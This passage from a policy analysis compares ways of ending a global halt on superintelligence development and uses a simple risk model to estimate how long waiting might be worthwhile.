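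Plan A argues for its own proposal over a complete halt because even a well-run halt could collapse within about a decade. It would favour the halt if the agreement seemed likely to be stable and more capable AI seemed likely to contribute little to safety early on. One participant in the debate is not convinced that Plan A offers a better way to end the restrictions than the draft agreement, since both depend on solving alignment. The participant adds that governments able to choose a slow restart now could also choose it after 30 years, unless the political situation had changed. Plan A expresses doubt that the political conditions would last.

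An indefinite prohibition needs no agreed test for ending it. Legislatures and treaty members would decide only whether to keep it, and the burden of proof would fall on anyone who wanted it lifted.

| Ending | Who decides | On what evidence | If alignment is never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional halt (Scher and colleagues) | Presumably the council, initially the United States and China | Years of successful research, expert consensus and working controls | The halt continues until it fails or its members abandon it |
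| Plan A | The United States and China together, advised by AI systems | Tests, monitoring and, ideally, proofs | The pause continues, with expert-level AI already in wide use |
| Indefinite prohibition | Successive governments | None needed to continue | Nothing changes, and the benefits remain out of reach |

A simple model shows how long it could make sense to wait for a solution. Suppose that building superintelligence now would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and that every decade of research halves this risk. Suppose also that waiting carries a constant yearly risk from secret projects and other dangers that a safe superintelligence could end. If the yearly risk is 1%, the best time to restart is after about 20 years, with a 72% chance of survival. If it is 0.2%, the best time is after about 42 years, with an 89% chance. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a more reliable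 mechanism justifies a longer wait by lowering the yearly risk.

If research stopped making progress while building superintelligence still carried a 50% risk, the model would give no date for a safe restart. If the prohibition carried a yearly risk of 1%, waiting would become as dangerous as building at once only after 69 years. Most people alive today would be better off waiting. Someone who cared only about humanity's survival in the very distant future might choose to build, because a prohibition with a constant risk eventually fails, while a successful superintelligence might end the danger for good. Governments could avoid that choice only by making the prohibition safer every decade, which might require the surveillance that its critics fear.
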